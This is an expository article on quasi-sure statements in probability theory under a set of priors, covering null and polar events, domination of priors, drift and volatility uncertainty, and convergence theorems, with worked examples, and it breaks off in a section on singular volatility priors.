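# Quasi-sure statements: what "almost surely" means under a set of probability measures

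## Null events and how two probability measures can disagree about them

In probability theory, a statement holds *quasi-surely* when it has probability one under every probability measure in a given set. The term extends *almost surely*, which refers to one measure. Mathematicians who work on financial markets use it when they do not want to rely only on one model of prices, and economists use it to describe people who cannot settle on one probability for each event.

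What holds "almost surely" under a measure depends only on which events have probability zero. Two forecasters with quite different probabilities can therefore accept the same almost-sure statements if they assign probability zero to the same events. If they do not, a claim that something happens "almost surely" is incomplete without a named measure.

### Events of probability zero

A probability model consists of a set Ω of outcomes, a collection of subsets of Ω called *events*, and a *probability measure* P. The complement of an event is also an event, and so is the union of countably many events. P assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with P(Ω) = 1. It is also countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. An event A with P(A) = 0 is a *null event* of P. A statement holds P-almost surely when it fails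 only at outcomes inside a null event.

Null events can happen, since a uniform draw from [0, 1] always produces some number, and each number has probability zero. By countable additivity, any countable set of numbers, such as the rationals, also has probability zero, so the draw is almost surely irrational. An uncountable union of null events need not be null, since the whole interval is a union of single points and has probability one.

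Continuous-time models depend heavily on null events. Theorists define limits, conditional expectations and stochastic integrals only up to a null event, and they treat random variables as the same object if they are almost surely equal. Without a reference measure, it is therefore unclear what the random variables are. Epstein and Ji (2011) point out in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* that the measure is for this reason part of the definition of every domain in such a model.

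### Equivalent, singular or neither

A measure Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every null event of P is also a null event of Q. The entry *Absolutely continuous measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a condition that appears stronger but is equivalent for probability measures: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that Q(A) < ε whenever P(A) < δ. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, Q ≪ P holds exactly when Q has a density with respect to P, which is a function f ≥ 0 such that Q(A) is the integral of f over A under P.

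P and Q are *equivalent* if each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so they have the same null events. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Singular measures* defines them as *singular* if there are disjoint events A and B with union Ω such that P(B) = Q(A) = 0. Then P(A) = 1 and Q(B) = 1, so anyone who learns whether the outcome lies in A or B can tell whether P or Q produced it, with zero probability of error under either measure.

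Three outcomes a, b and c are enough to show how two measures can disagree about null events. Let P = (1/2, 1/2, 0), so that {c} is the only nonempty null event of P. The statement "the outcome is not c" then holds P-almost surely. The table compares P with three other measures and shows whether the statement holds almost surely under each.

| Q | Non-empty null events of Q | Probability under Q that the outcome is not c | Relation to P |
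|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | {c} | 1 | equivalent |
| (0, 0, 1) | {a}, {b}, {a, b} | 0 | singular |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | {a} | 1/2 | neither |

The measure (1/3, 2/3, 0) has density 2/3 at a and 4/3 at b with respect to P. It has the same null events as P, so the same statements hold almost surely under both. The measure (0, 0, 1) and P are singular, because {a, b} has probability one under P and zero under (0, 0, 1). The measures P and (0, 1/2, 1/2) are neither equivalent nor singular. They are not equivalent because a is null only under (0, 1/2, 1/2) and c is null only under P. They are not singular because b has positive probability under both, so no event has probability one under one measure and zero under the other. Absolute continuity can also hold in only one direction. The measure (0, 1, 0) is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but P is not absolutely continuous with respect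 to (0, 1, 0), because a is null under (0, 1, 0) and not under P.

With finitely many outcomes, one can determine all this by listing those with positive probability. This fails on larger spaces, because single outcomes often have probability zero under every measure of interest. Suppose each base-three digit of a number in [0, 1] is set to 0 or 2 by a fair coin flip. No single value has positive probability, but the number always falls in the Cantor set, which has total length zero, so its law is singular to the uniform law. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses this example to correct what it describes as a common mistake, the belief that a singular measure must concentrate its mass on individual points.

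A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 give another example. For any finite number of tosses, the two laws are equivalent because every sequence of heads and tails has positive probability under both. For an infinite run of tosses, they are singular. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads is almost surely 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the other, and no sequence has both shares.

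### Splitting one measure against another

The in-between case also occurs with continuous distributions. Let P be the uniform law on [0, 1] and Q the uniform law on [1/2, 3/2]. The interval (1, 3/2] is null under P but has probability 1/2 under Q, and [0, 1/2) is null under Q but has probability 1/2 under P. On the overlap [1/2, 1], both measures equal length, so they have the same null events there.

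The *Lebesgue decomposition* makes this kind of splitting general. Given P, one can write any other probability measure Q in exactly one way as a sum

Q = Qₐ + Qₛ,

where Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to P and Qₛ is singular to P. (Both parts are measures whose total mass may be less than one.) For the two uniform laws, Qₐ is the part of Q on [1/2, 1], with density 1 there and 0 on the rest of [0, 1], and Qₛ is the part on (1, 3/2]. Each has mass 1/2. Absolute continuity is the case Qₛ = 0 and singularity is the case Qₐ = 0.

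The equal halves are specific to that example. In general, the mass of the absolutely continuous part can depend on which measure is the reference. Take P = (1/2, 1/2, 0) again and Q = (0, 1/10, 9/10). The absolutely continuous part of Q with respect to P has mass 1/10, while that of P with respect to Q has mass 1/2.

### What a set of priors represents

In this field, a *prior* is a probability measure that a modeller or decision maker considers a possible description of the world. A set of priors, written 𝒫, contains those she is not willing to rule out. Economists call uncertainty without known odds *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds in 1921. The more recent term is *ambiguity*.

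Not knowing what an urn contains is enough to produce priors with different null events. The standard small example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If k of the balls are black, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, k/90 and (60 − k)/90. Since k can be any whole number from 0 to 60, there are 61 priors. Most of them are equivalent, but "black" is a null event when k = 0 and "yellow" is a null event when k = 60.

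The same situation arises on a larger scale in financial models. A bank that is unsure which pricing model to use may misprice the contracts it sells, and Cont (2006) sets out to measure that exposure in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*. Burzoni and Maggis (2020) analyse markets under Knightian uncertainty with no specific assumptions on the class of priors. In their setting, *polar* events, which are null under every prior, take the role that null events have under a single measure.

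Epstein and Ji use a case from econometrics to argue against weighting the priors and averaging them into one measure. Suppose experts propose two models of how the variability of an asset price evolves. Both fit the data about equally well, but they have quite different implications for pricing derivatives. Giving each model probability 1/2 would commit a decision maker to the view that one of the two is true, when other models, including many between them, may fit just as well. Epstein and Ji instead let her admit every process whose variability stays between the two models' forecasts.

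They also report the objection that one can estimate the variability of asset prices so well that ambiguity about it is implausible. They reply that this assumes a stationary environment with a tight connection between past and future. They do not dispute the quality of past estimates, so their reply will persuade readers who expect markets to change character but will be much less convincing to those who think markets mostly stay the same.

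### Brownian motion, drift and volatility

Many of the priors in this literature are laws of random paths, and most of these are variations on *Brownian motion*, a random continuous path B that starts at 0. Its changes over non-overlapping stretches of time are independent, and its change over a stretch of length t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t. It resembles a random walk with very many very small steps. The law of Brownian motion, a probability measure on the space of continuous paths, is called *Wiener measure*.

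Adding a trend μt to the path gives it a *drift* μ. Multiplying the path by a constant σ > 0 gives it a *volatility* σ, so its change over a time interval of length t has variance σ²t.

Over a finite horizon T, two laws with different constant volatilities are singular, while two that differ only in a constant drift are equivalent. If [0, T] is cut into n equal steps, the squared changes of σB over the steps have a sum with mean σ²T and variance 2σ⁴T²/n. The variance vanishes as n grows, and in the limit the sum, known as the *quadratic variation* of the path, equals σ²T. With T = 1 and n = 10,000, a volatility of 0.2 gives a sum of about 0.04 with a standard deviation below 0.0006, while a volatility of 0.3 gives about 0.09 with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. A single path is therefore enough to tell the two apart. A constant drift adds μ²T²/n to the mean of the sum, a term that vanishes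 in the limit.

According to Epstein and Ji, earlier continuous-time economic models of ambiguity relied on Girsanov's theorem, a rule for changing from one measure to another that alters only the drift. All the priors in those models were equivalent, so one reference measure could define the null events. When volatility is ambiguous, priors in general "disagree about which scenarios are possible", and one reference measure can no longer define the null events for all of them.

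### Where the word comes from

The prefix "quasi" comes from potential theory, the mathematics of electric and gravitational fields. In that theory, the *capacity* of a body is roughly the charge it can hold at unit potential. Capacity is finer than volume because it can distinguish between sets of volume zero. In three-dimensional space, a flat disc and a line segment both have volume zero, but only the disc has positive capacity. A Brownian path that starts elsewhere hits the disc with positive probability but almost surely misses the segment. Sets that Brownian motion almost surely misses in this way are called *polar*, which is how that word entered probability.

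Many theorems about potentials hold everywhere except on a set of capacity zero. In *Le principe du maximum en théorie du potentiel*, Cartan and Deny used *quasi-partout*, "quasi-everywhere", for a property that fails only on a set of outer capacity zero, and *à peu près partout* for one that fails only on a set of inner capacity zero. Outer capacity measures a set by the open sets that contain it, and inner capacity by its compact subsets. Choquet (1954), in *Theory of Capacities*, began by asking whether the two capacities are equal for every Borel set, the kind of set one meets in practice. He proved that they are, and in the process built a general theory of set functions that need not add up over disjoint sets. The largest probability that any prior in 𝒫 gives to an event is such a function. If 𝒫 consists of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the disjoint events {a, b} and {c} each have a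 largest probability of 1, and so does their union.

Paul Malliavin extended capacities to the space of Brownian paths. *Quasi-sure convergence theorem in p-variation distance for stochastic differential equations* (Boedihardjo and Qian, 2012) describes the capacity of an open set of paths as the smallest possible norm of a non-negative function that is at least 1 on the set. The norm includes the function's derivatives up to some order as well as its values. Malliavin called a set *slim* if its capacity is zero for every order of derivative and every exponent in the norm. Slim sets are null under Wiener measure, but many null sets are not slim. In this tradition, a property of paths holds "quasi-surely" if it holds outside a slim set, and *A Quasi-sure Non-degeneracy Property for the Brownian Rough Path* (2016) still uses this definition.

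A null set need not be slim, and Brownian motion in dimension four gives an example. In three or more dimensions, a Brownian path almost surely tends to infinity. Masatoshi Fukushima studied a process that runs in a second time parameter and whose state at each moment is an entire Brownian path, which changes gradually. At any fixed moment the path almost surely tends to infinity, but there are uncountably many moments, so countable additivity does not rule out exceptional ones. Kono (1984), in *4-Dimensional Brownian Motion is Recurrent with Positive Capacity*, recounts Fukushima's result that there are none in dimension five and above, so the paths tend to infinity quasi-everywhere. In dimension four, as Kono's title indicates, the paths that keep coming back form a set of positive capacity, even though that set has probability zero under Wiener measure.

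The work described so far used one underlying measure and sought a stricter notion of "negligible" than that measure could supply. In a 2006 article on hedging when volatility is uncertain, Laurent Denis and Claude Martini started instead from a family of priors that no single measure dominates. They built a capacity from the family and developed stochastic integration outside the sets of capacity zero. Epstein and Ji use quasi-sure stochastic analysis in their model of utility and credit it to Denis and Martini. In that model, two random variables count as equal if they are almost surely equal under every prior in the decision maker's set.

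## What a quasi-sure statement says, and when one measure can replace the set

When priors have different null events, a modeller can still look for statements that have probability one under all of them. Langner and Svindland (2026), in *P-Sensitive Functions and Localizations*, describe these statements with one function of events, the *upper probability*

c(A) = sup { P(A) : P in 𝒫 }.

The number c(A) is the supremum of the probabilities that the priors give to A. An event A is *polar* if c(A) = 0, and a property holds *quasi-surely* if it holds outside a polar event. Since probabilities are never negative, their supremum is zero exactly when all of them are zero, so the polar events are those that are null under every prior.

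Quasi-sure statements depend only on which events have upper probability c equal to zero. In Ellsberg's urn, the upper probability of black is 2/3, and it would fall to 1/3 if someone counted the balls and found 30 black ones. The same quasi-sure statements would hold before and after the count, because the empty event is the only polar one in both cases.

An upper probability of 1 is also weak information, because an event and its complement can both have it. With the priors (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) on the outcomes a, b and c, for example, {c} and its complement both have upper probability 1. An event holds quasi-surely only if its *lowest* probability over the priors is 1.

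### Equality, order and negation

Two random variables X and Y are quasi-surely equal if {X ≠ Y} is polar. Langner and Svindland treat such variables as one object, just as probabilists treat almost surely equal variables under a single measure. They define the *quasi-sure order* by X ≼ Y if {X > Y} is polar. If X ≼ Y and Y ≼ X, then X and Y are quasi-surely equal, because {X ≠ Y} is the union of the polar events {X > Y} and {Y > X}.

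A single prior can make a quasi-sure statement false. X and Y are not quasi-surely equal if one prior gives {X ≠ Y} positive probability, however small, even if they are almost surely equal under all the others. For example, let the priors on the outcomes a, b and c be (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), let X be 1 at c and 0 elsewhere, and let Y be 0 everywhere. X and Y are almost surely equal under the first prior and differ with probability 1/2 under the second, so they are neither quasi-surely equal nor quasi-surely different.

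Strict inequalities need the same care. If a bet pays X, where 0 ≼ X and X is not quasi-surely zero, then it has no chance of a loss under any prior and some chance of a gain under at least one. A decision maker who believes another prior in the set may still be certain that the bet pays nothing.

Under the priors (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the event {c} has probability 0 and 1 respectively, so someone who knew the correct prior would have no doubt about {c}. Yet neither {c} nor its complement holds quasi-surely, because each has probability 0 under one of the priors. This cannot happen with a single measure, because if an event has probability 0 or 1, either it or its complement holds almost surely.

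### Joining many statements

If several statements each hold quasi-surely, one would like to say that they hold together. This works for countably many. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008), in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*, record the inequality behind it:

c(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ ...) ≤ c(A₁) + c(A₂) + ...

For each prior P, the probability of the union of the Aₙ is at most the sum of the P(Aₙ), which is at most the sum of the c(Aₙ). Taking the supremum over P shows that c(⋃Aₙ) is also at most the sum of the c(Aₙ). If every Aₙ is polar, this sum is zero, so the union is polar.

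Denis and colleagues use this to define a largest value for |X| that ignores polar events. Let m be the infimum of all numbers that |X| quasi-surely does not exceed. Then m is itself such a number, because |X| ≤ m + 1/k holds quasi-surely for every k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and these countably many statements together give |X| ≤ m quasi-surely.

The same authors derive a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the upper probabilities c(Aₙ) have a finite sum, then quasi-surely only finitely many of the events Aₙ occur. The proof applies the ordinary lemma under each prior.

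Even under a single prior, uncountably many statements can each hold almost surely without almost surely all holding together, because an uncountable union of null events need not be null. This matters when comparing random processes, since there is one statement for each time. Let U be a uniform draw from [0, 1], let Yₜ = 0 at every time t in [0, 1], and let Xₜ be 1 if t = U and 0 otherwise. At any fixed time the two processes are almost surely equal, yet their paths differ at every outcome.

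Denis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, *quasi-modification*, for a process that quasi-surely equals another at each fixed time. If both processes have continuous paths, they are quasi-surely equal at all times simultaneously, because the equalities hold together at the countably many rational times and continuity extends them to the rest.

For some sets of priors, any number of statements that each hold quasi-surely also hold together quasi-surely. Liebrich, Maggis and Svindland (2022), in *Model Uncertainty*, consider the set of all *point masses* on [0, 1], the measures δₓ that give probability one to a single point x. Every nonempty event contains some x and so has probability one under δₓ. Only the empty event is therefore polar, and "quasi-surely" means "at every outcome".

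### One exceptional set, or one for each prior

The definition of "polar" so far applies only to events. But the set where a statement fails may not be an event, in which case the priors do not assign it a probability. Authors follow one of two conventions for such sets.

Klein and Köstenberger (2026), in *Can the L^1-L^∞ duality be restored for non-dominated families of probability measures?*, call a set polar if it lies inside one event that is null under all the priors (a *common cover*). Soner, Touzi and Zhang (2011), in *Quasi-sure Stochastic Analysis through Aggregation*, say that a property holds quasi-surely if it holds almost surely under each prior. The exceptional set must then lie inside a null event of each prior P, but that event may change with P (*separate covers*).

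A set with a common cover also has separate covers, since the same event works for every prior. The converse holds if the set is itself an event A. If, for every prior P, A lies inside a null event of P, then P(A) = 0 for every P, so A is its own common cover. The conventions therefore agree on measurable events. This includes whether two ordinary random variables X and Y are quasi-surely equal, because {X ≠ Y} is an event.

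The conventions differ on some nonmeasurable sets. To see this, let 𝒫 consist of all *atomless* laws on the real line, those that give every point probability zero. Under the common-cover convention, the negligible sets are then exactly the countable ones. *Polar forcings and measured extensions* (Larson and Zapletal, 2022) gives this as a basic example. A countable set is null under every atomless law by countable additivity. An uncountable Borel set contains a copy of the Cantor set, and the coin-flipping law on that copy is atomless and gives the Borel set probability one. So no uncountable Borel set is polar, which means only countable sets have a common cover.

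If the null event containing a set can differ from prior to prior, uncountable sets can also be negligible. Set theorists call a set *universally null* if every atomless law has a null event that contains it. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1908 that an uncountable universally null set of real numbers exists, as Larson, Neeman and Shelah (2010) recount in *Universally measurable sets in generic extensions*. Such a set is negligible under each prior in 𝒫, but no single polar event contains it.

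One can build an example from infinite sequences of positive integers. (Continued fractions match these sequences with the irrational numbers above 1, so the example carries over to the line.) A sequence g *outgrows* a sequence f if g(n) > f(n) for all but finitely many n. Given any countable list f₁, f₂, ..., the sequence g(n) = 1 + max(f₁(n), ..., fₙ(n)) outgrows every member. We can therefore start with any sequence and keep adding one that outgrows all those chosen so far, with one stage for each countable ordinal. Each stage has only countably many before it, so the next sequence always exists. There are uncountably many stages, so the resulting set S is uncountable. Each member of S has only countably many predecessors, and every later member outgrows it.

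Suppose S were not null under some atomless law. The proof that this is impossible goes as follows.

1. Among the events that contain S, choose one with the smallest probability, and condition the law on it. Every event that contains S now has probability one.
2. Draw two sequences f and g independently from this conditional law.
3. Fix g at some member of S. All members of S outgrow g except g itself and its countably many predecessors. These exceptions have probability zero because the law is atomless, so f outgrows g with probability one.
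4. The sequences g for which this is true form an event that contains S, and that event has probability one. So f outgrows g with probability one when both are random.
5. The two draws have the same law, so g also outgrows f with probability one. Two sequences cannot outgrow each other, which is a contradiction.

*Forcing and cardinal invariants of universally null sets* (Goto, 2026) cites Recław's more general theorem that every set well-ordered by a Borel relation is universally null. The standard axioms of set theory don't determine how large universally null sets can be. Goto shows that one well-known model of these axioms contains a universally null set with as many elements as the real line, while another model contains none larger than the smallest uncountable size.

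The choice of convention also affects which functions count as random variables. Cohen (2011), in *Quasi-sure analysis, aggregation and dual representations of sublinear expectations in general spaces*, uses separate covers and counts a set as an event if it belongs to the completion of the Borel sets under every prior. Completing the Borel sets under P means adding all subsets of P's null events. If 𝒫 consists of all point masses on [0, 1], every subset of [0, 1] is then an event, although only the empty set is polar. Cohen finds this "perfectly reasonable", since the expectation of a function under δₓ is its value at x.

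Adding the uniform law to the point masses leaves the empty set as the only polar event. But a measurable set must now also belong to the completion of the Borel sets under the uniform law, and some subsets of [0, 1] do not. So two sets of priors with the same polar events can have different random variables under Cohen's definition. If one admits only Borel functions, the added prior makes no difference.

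### Adding mixtures and limits

A modeller who regards several priors as possible may also want to include their weighted averages. As Klein and Köstenberger note, this never changes the polar events. Take priors P₁, P₂, ... and nonnegative weights λ₁, λ₂, ... with sum 1. The mixture gives an event A the probability

λ₁P₁(A) + λ₂P₂(A) + ...,

which is zero if A is polar. The mixture therefore adds no new possibilities, and since the original priors are still in the set, it removes none either.

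Adding a probability measure to the set leaves the polar events unchanged if the measure gives them all probability zero, whether or not it is a mixture of the existing priors. All such measures together form the largest set of priors with the same polar events. So someone who knew every quasi-sure statement still could not work out which priors a decision maker started with.

Adding limits to a set of priors is less harmless, because a quasi-sure statement can fail under a limit law. A sequence of laws *converges weakly* to a law P if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its expectation under P. Let Uₙ be the uniform law on the interval (0, 1/n). As n grows, the interval shrinks towards 0 and Uₙ converges weakly to the point mass δ₀. The outcome is almost surely positive under every Uₙ, so {0} is polar for this set of priors, but {0} has probability one under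 δ₀. Closing the set under weak limits, perhaps for mathematical convenience, therefore means giving up the quasi-sure statement that the outcome is positive.

Adding a weak limit P of the measures Pₙ can change which events are polar, because weak convergence does not guarantee that Pₙ(A) converges to P(A) for every event A. If Pₙ(A) does converge to P(A) for every A, then P gives zero probability to each event that is polar for the sequence, so adding P leaves the polar events unchanged.

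### When one measure is enough

A set of priors is *dominated* if there is a probability measure Q whose null events are all polar. Soner and colleagues remark that the question of how to handle many priors then "trivializes", because one can work with the null events of Q.

Not every dominating measure can replace 𝒫. Let 𝒫 contain only the uniform law on [0, 1/2], and let Q be the uniform law on [0, 1]. Q dominates 𝒫, and the statement "the outcome is at most 1/2" holds quasi-surely, but its probability under Q is only 1/2. "Almost surely" under a single measure is equivalent to "quasi-surely" only if the measure's null events are exactly the polar events.

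Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage showed how to find such a measure in a 1949 paper on statistics. They proved that a dominated set contains a countable list of priors P₁, P₂, ... with the same polar events as the whole set. Liebrich and colleagues call the proof method exhaustion, because it collects priors until no other prior can add anything.

1. Let Q dominate 𝒫. Every P in 𝒫 is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and so has a density. Let S(P) be the event where this density is positive. An event A is null under P exactly when Q(A ∩ S(P)) = 0.
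2. For each countable list of priors in 𝒫, take the union of their events S(P) and compute its probability under Q. Let s be the supremum of the resulting numbers over all such lists. For each m = 1, 2, 3, ... choose a list whose union has probability above s − 1/m, and merge all the chosen lists into one. The merged list P₁, P₂, ... is still countable, and its union S* has Q(S*) = s.
3. Let P be any prior in 𝒫. The part of S(P) outside S* is null under Q. Otherwise, adding P to the merged list would produce a countable list whose union had probability above s.
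4. Now let A be null under every Pₙ in the merged list. By step 1, Q(A ∩ S(Pₙ)) = 0 for every n, so Q(A ∩ S*) = 0. For any P in 𝒫, the set A ∩ S(P) has a part inside S*, which is null under Q, and a part outside S*, which is null by step 3. So P(A) = 0, and A is polar.

The last move is to combine the list into one measure,

P* = P₁/2 + P₂/4 + P₃/8 + ...

If the list is finite, one can repeat its last member indefinitely. P*(A) is zero exactly when every Pₙ(A) is zero, and by step 4 this happens exactly when A is polar. A statement therefore holds quasi-surely under 𝒫 if and only if it holds almost surely under P*. Any other positive weights that add up to 1 would work in place of 2⁻ⁿ.

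The measure P* determines which events are null, but it need not represent anyone's beliefs. A decision maker can define her random variables with P* and still judge each bet by its expected values under all the priors in 𝒫. Epstein and Ji's objection to averaging two volatility models therefore does not apply to this use of P*. They object that averaging commits her to one of the models being true.

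Every countable set of priors is therefore dominated by a mixture of all its members. For example, the laws of Brownian motion with volatilities 0.2 and 0.3 are singular, but the half-and-half mixture dominates them both. Epstein and Ji point out that this construction doesn't apply to their own set of priors because that set is uncountable. Some uncountable sets are still dominated. All the normal laws on the line, with any mean and any positive variance, have the same null events as length. But an uncountable family of pairwise singular priors never has a dominating measure.

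Domination also makes the two conventions for exceptional sets agree. If a set has separate covers, then for each n it lies in an event Nₙ that is null under Pₙ. It therefore lies in the intersection of N₁, N₂, ..., which is null under every Pₙ and hence polar, so this intersection is a common cover. The two conventions disagree for the set of all atomless laws on the line, so that set cannot be dominated.

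Langner and Svindland call a set 𝒞 of random variables *𝒫-sensitive* if one can decide whether a random variable X belongs to it by looking at one measure at a time. More precisely, if for every probability measure that gives zero to all polar events, some member of 𝒞 equals X almost surely under that measure, then X must belong to 𝒞. They prove that all sets of random variables are 𝒫-sensitive if and only if 𝒫 is dominated.

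If 𝒫 is dominated, P* is one of the measures to check, and any member of 𝒞 that equals X almost surely under P* also equals X quasi-surely.

The set of all point masses on [0, 1] shows how the property can fail without domination. Let 𝒞 consist of the indicators (1 on the set, 0 elsewhere) of all Borel subsets of [0, 1] that leave out at least one point. Any probability measure gives positive probability to at most countably many points, so some point x has probability zero. Under that measure, the constant 1 almost surely equals the indicator of [0, 1] without x, which belongs to 𝒞. The constant 1 therefore passes the test for each measure, though no member of 𝒞 equals it everywhere.

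### Uncertainty about drift

Uncertainty about the drift of a random path is an important dominated case. Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein built a model of utility around it. Epstein and Ji obtain that model as the special case of their own in which volatility is a known process and the drift can take any value in an interval, which may depend on time and the path so far. This set contains uncountably many priors, but they all have the same null events.

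A constant drift shows why. Let P₀ be Wiener measure for paths B over [0, T], and let P^μ be the law of Brownian motion with drift μ. The endpoint B_T is normal with variance T under both laws, with mean 0 under P₀ and mean μT under P^μ. Dividing one normal density by the other at the point x gives

exp(−(x − μT)²/2T + x²/2T) = exp(μx − μ²T/2).

Given the endpoint B_T, the rest of the path has the same law for every constant drift. The density of P^μ with respect to P₀ for the whole path is therefore the endpoint ratio evaluated at x = B_T. This density is positive everywhere, so P^μ and P₀ are equivalent.

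Girsanov's theorem extends this to a drift θₜ that changes with time and with the past of the path. If θₜ always lies between −κ and κ, the density is

exp( ∫θₜ dBₜ − ½ ∫θₜ² dt ),

with both integrals over [0, T]. This too is positive almost surely, and so all these priors are equivalent to P₀. A statement holds quasi-surely for the whole set exactly when it holds almost surely for Brownian motion without drift.

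Expected values still depend on the prior. As the drift ranges over [−κ, κ], the expected value of B_T ranges from −κT to κT.

The argument works only if the volatility is bounded away from zero. With a known volatility σ, the theorem applies to the drift divided by σ, which is why Epstein and Ji assume a positive lower bound on volatility. At zero volatility, a path with constant drift would be a straight line with that slope, so any two different constant drifts would give singular laws. The horizon must also be finite. Over an infinite horizon, Bₜ/t almost surely tends to the drift, so two different constant drifts again give singular laws.

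### Why the usual convergence theorems can fail

A sequence can converge quasi-surely but at different speeds under different priors. This affects the *upper expectation* 𝔼[X], the supremum of the expected values of X over all priors in 𝒫, because the prior that gives the largest expected value can change from one step to the next.

Monotone convergence holds for increasing sequences. Suppose nonnegative random variables Xₙ increase to X. Under each prior P, the expected value of Xₙ increases to that of X by the ordinary monotone convergence theorem. This limit is a supremum over n, so one can exchange it with the supremum over P. Hence 𝔼[Xₙ] increases to 𝔼[X], as Denis and colleagues note. For a decreasing sequence, the limit is an infimum over n, which one cannot in general exchange with the supremum over P.

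The uniform laws Uₖ on (0, 1/k) give a counterexample. Let Xₙ be the indicator of the interval (0, 1/n). At every outcome Xₙ decreases to 0, because any positive number is outside the interval once n is large enough. The expected value of Xₙ under Uₖ is k/n if k is less than n, and 1 otherwise. The table shows some of these values and the expected value under the mixture P* that gives weight 2⁻ᵏ to Uₖ.

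| Random variable | Under U₁ | Under U₁₀ | Under U₁₀₀ | Under P* | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁₀ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.2 | 1 |
| X₁₀₀ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | about 0.02 | 1 |
| X₁₀₀₀ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 0.002 | 1 |

The values in every column for a single measure tend to zero, but the upper expectation 𝔼[Xₙ] is 1 for all n because Xₙ equals 1 almost surely under the prior Uₙ. The set of priors is countable and hence dominated, and its polar events are exactly the null events of P*. A statement therefore holds quasi-surely exactly when it holds P*-almost surely, but the expectation of Xₙ under P* tends to zero while 𝔼[Xₙ] does not.

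Making all the priors equivalent does not help either. The mixtures (Uₖ + U₁)/2 all have the same null events as the uniform law on (0, 1), but the upper expectation of Xₙ over them is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which tends to 1/2.

Possamaï (2018), in *Second Order Backward Stochastic Differential Equations under Monotonicity Condition*, warns that the monotone and dominated convergence theorems may fail because no single measure dominates all his priors. The uniform laws show that these theorems can fail even when a dominating measure exists.

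The sequence in the example does not *converge in capacity*, which would require the upper probability c(|Xₙ − X| > ε) to tend to zero for every ε > 0. Under the uniform laws, c(Xₙ > 1/2) is 1 for every n. Almost sure convergence under one prior implies convergence in probability, the corresponding property, but quasi-sure convergence under many priors need not imply convergence in capacity, as *Backward stochastic differential equations under super linear G-expectation and associated Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2010) notes in an appendix.

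The appendix also proves a partial converse. If Xₙ converges to X in capacity, then some subsequence converges to X quasi-surely. One can choose the subsequence so that the upper probability that its k-th term differs from X by more than 1/k is at most 1/k². These bounds have a finite sum, so quasi-sure convergence follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

If the variables also lie between −M and M, convergence in capacity is enough for expected values. Under any prior, the expected values of Xₙ and X differ by at most

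ε + 2M · c(|Xₙ − X| > ε).

The bound is the same for all priors, so the upper expectations converge.

This problem does not arise on a finite set of outcomes. *Sublinear expectation structure under countable state space* (2024) proves that upper expectations converge there for both decreasing and increasing sequences. They converge because the largest difference between Xₙ and X over the outcomes tends to zero, and the same bound on the error holds under every prior.

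With infinitely many outcomes, adding the missing weak limits to 𝒫 may not solve the problem. A set of priors is *weakly compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a prior in the set. Adding δ₀ to the laws Uₖ makes the set weakly compact, but the upper expectation of Xₙ is still 1, because the expectations under the Uₖ do not change.

Adding δ₀ to the set does repair a continuous version of the example. Let Yₙ(x) = max(0, 1 − nx) for x in [0, 1]. These functions decrease to the indicator of {0}. Without δ₀, this limit is quasi-surely 0, but the upper expectation of each Yₙ is 1. With δ₀ in the set, {0} is no longer polar, and the upper expectation of the limit is also 1.

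With unbounded variables, convergence can fail even when the set of priors is weakly compact and the variables are continuous. Denis and colleagues give an example on the positive integers. Under P₁ the outcome is always 1. For n ≥ 2, the outcome under Pₙ is n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. This set is weakly compact because Pₙ converges weakly to P₁. Let X be the outcome, for example the size of an insurance loss. Its expected value under Pₙ is 2 − 1/n for n ≥ 2, so the upper expectation is 2. If n is above some level m, the loss n has probability 1/n under Pₙ and contributes 1 to the expected value. The upper expectation of the losses above m is therefore 1, however large m is. Denis and colleagues recover convergence for decreasing sequences by requiring a weakly compact set of priors, along with conditions that limit such tails and make the variables continuous outside events of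 small upper probability.

Bounded drift uncertainty avoids these failures for bounded variables. If the drift lies between −κ and κ over [0, T], the square of each prior's density has expected value at most exp(κ²T) under Wiener measure P₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

c(A) ≤ exp(κ²T/2) · √P₀(A)

for every event A. With κ = 0.5 and T = 1, an event with probability one in a million under P₀ has a probability of at most about 0.0011 under any of the priors. If a sequence of random variables converges almost surely under P₀, the probability under P₀ of a difference larger than ε tends to zero, and by this bound the upper probability does too. Almost sure convergence under one measure thus gives convergence in capacity for the whole set.

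## Singular priors: one statement split over disjoint sets

Over a finite horizon, priors that differ only in a bounded drift have the same null events, but priors with different constant volatilities are mutually singular. The standard example is Brownian motion on [0, 1], with law L when the volatility is 0.1 and law H when it is 0.2.

### Two volatilities, two sets of paths

Let Vₙ be the sum of the squared changes of the path over 2ⁿ equal steps of [0, 1]. Its limit is the quadratic variation, which is 0.01 under L and 0.04 under H. The variance of Vₙ is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probabilities that Vₙ differs from its limit by more than ε have a finite sum over n, for every ε > 0. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the convergence is therefore almost sure under each measure.

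Let S_L be the event that Vₙ converges to 0.01, and S_H the event that it converges to 0.04. The two events are disjoint, since a sequence has at most one limit. An event *carries* a measure if it has probability one under that measure. Thus S_L carries L and S_H carries H. The paths in neither set form a polar event. This event includes every smooth path, because Vₙ tends to 0 on smooth paths.

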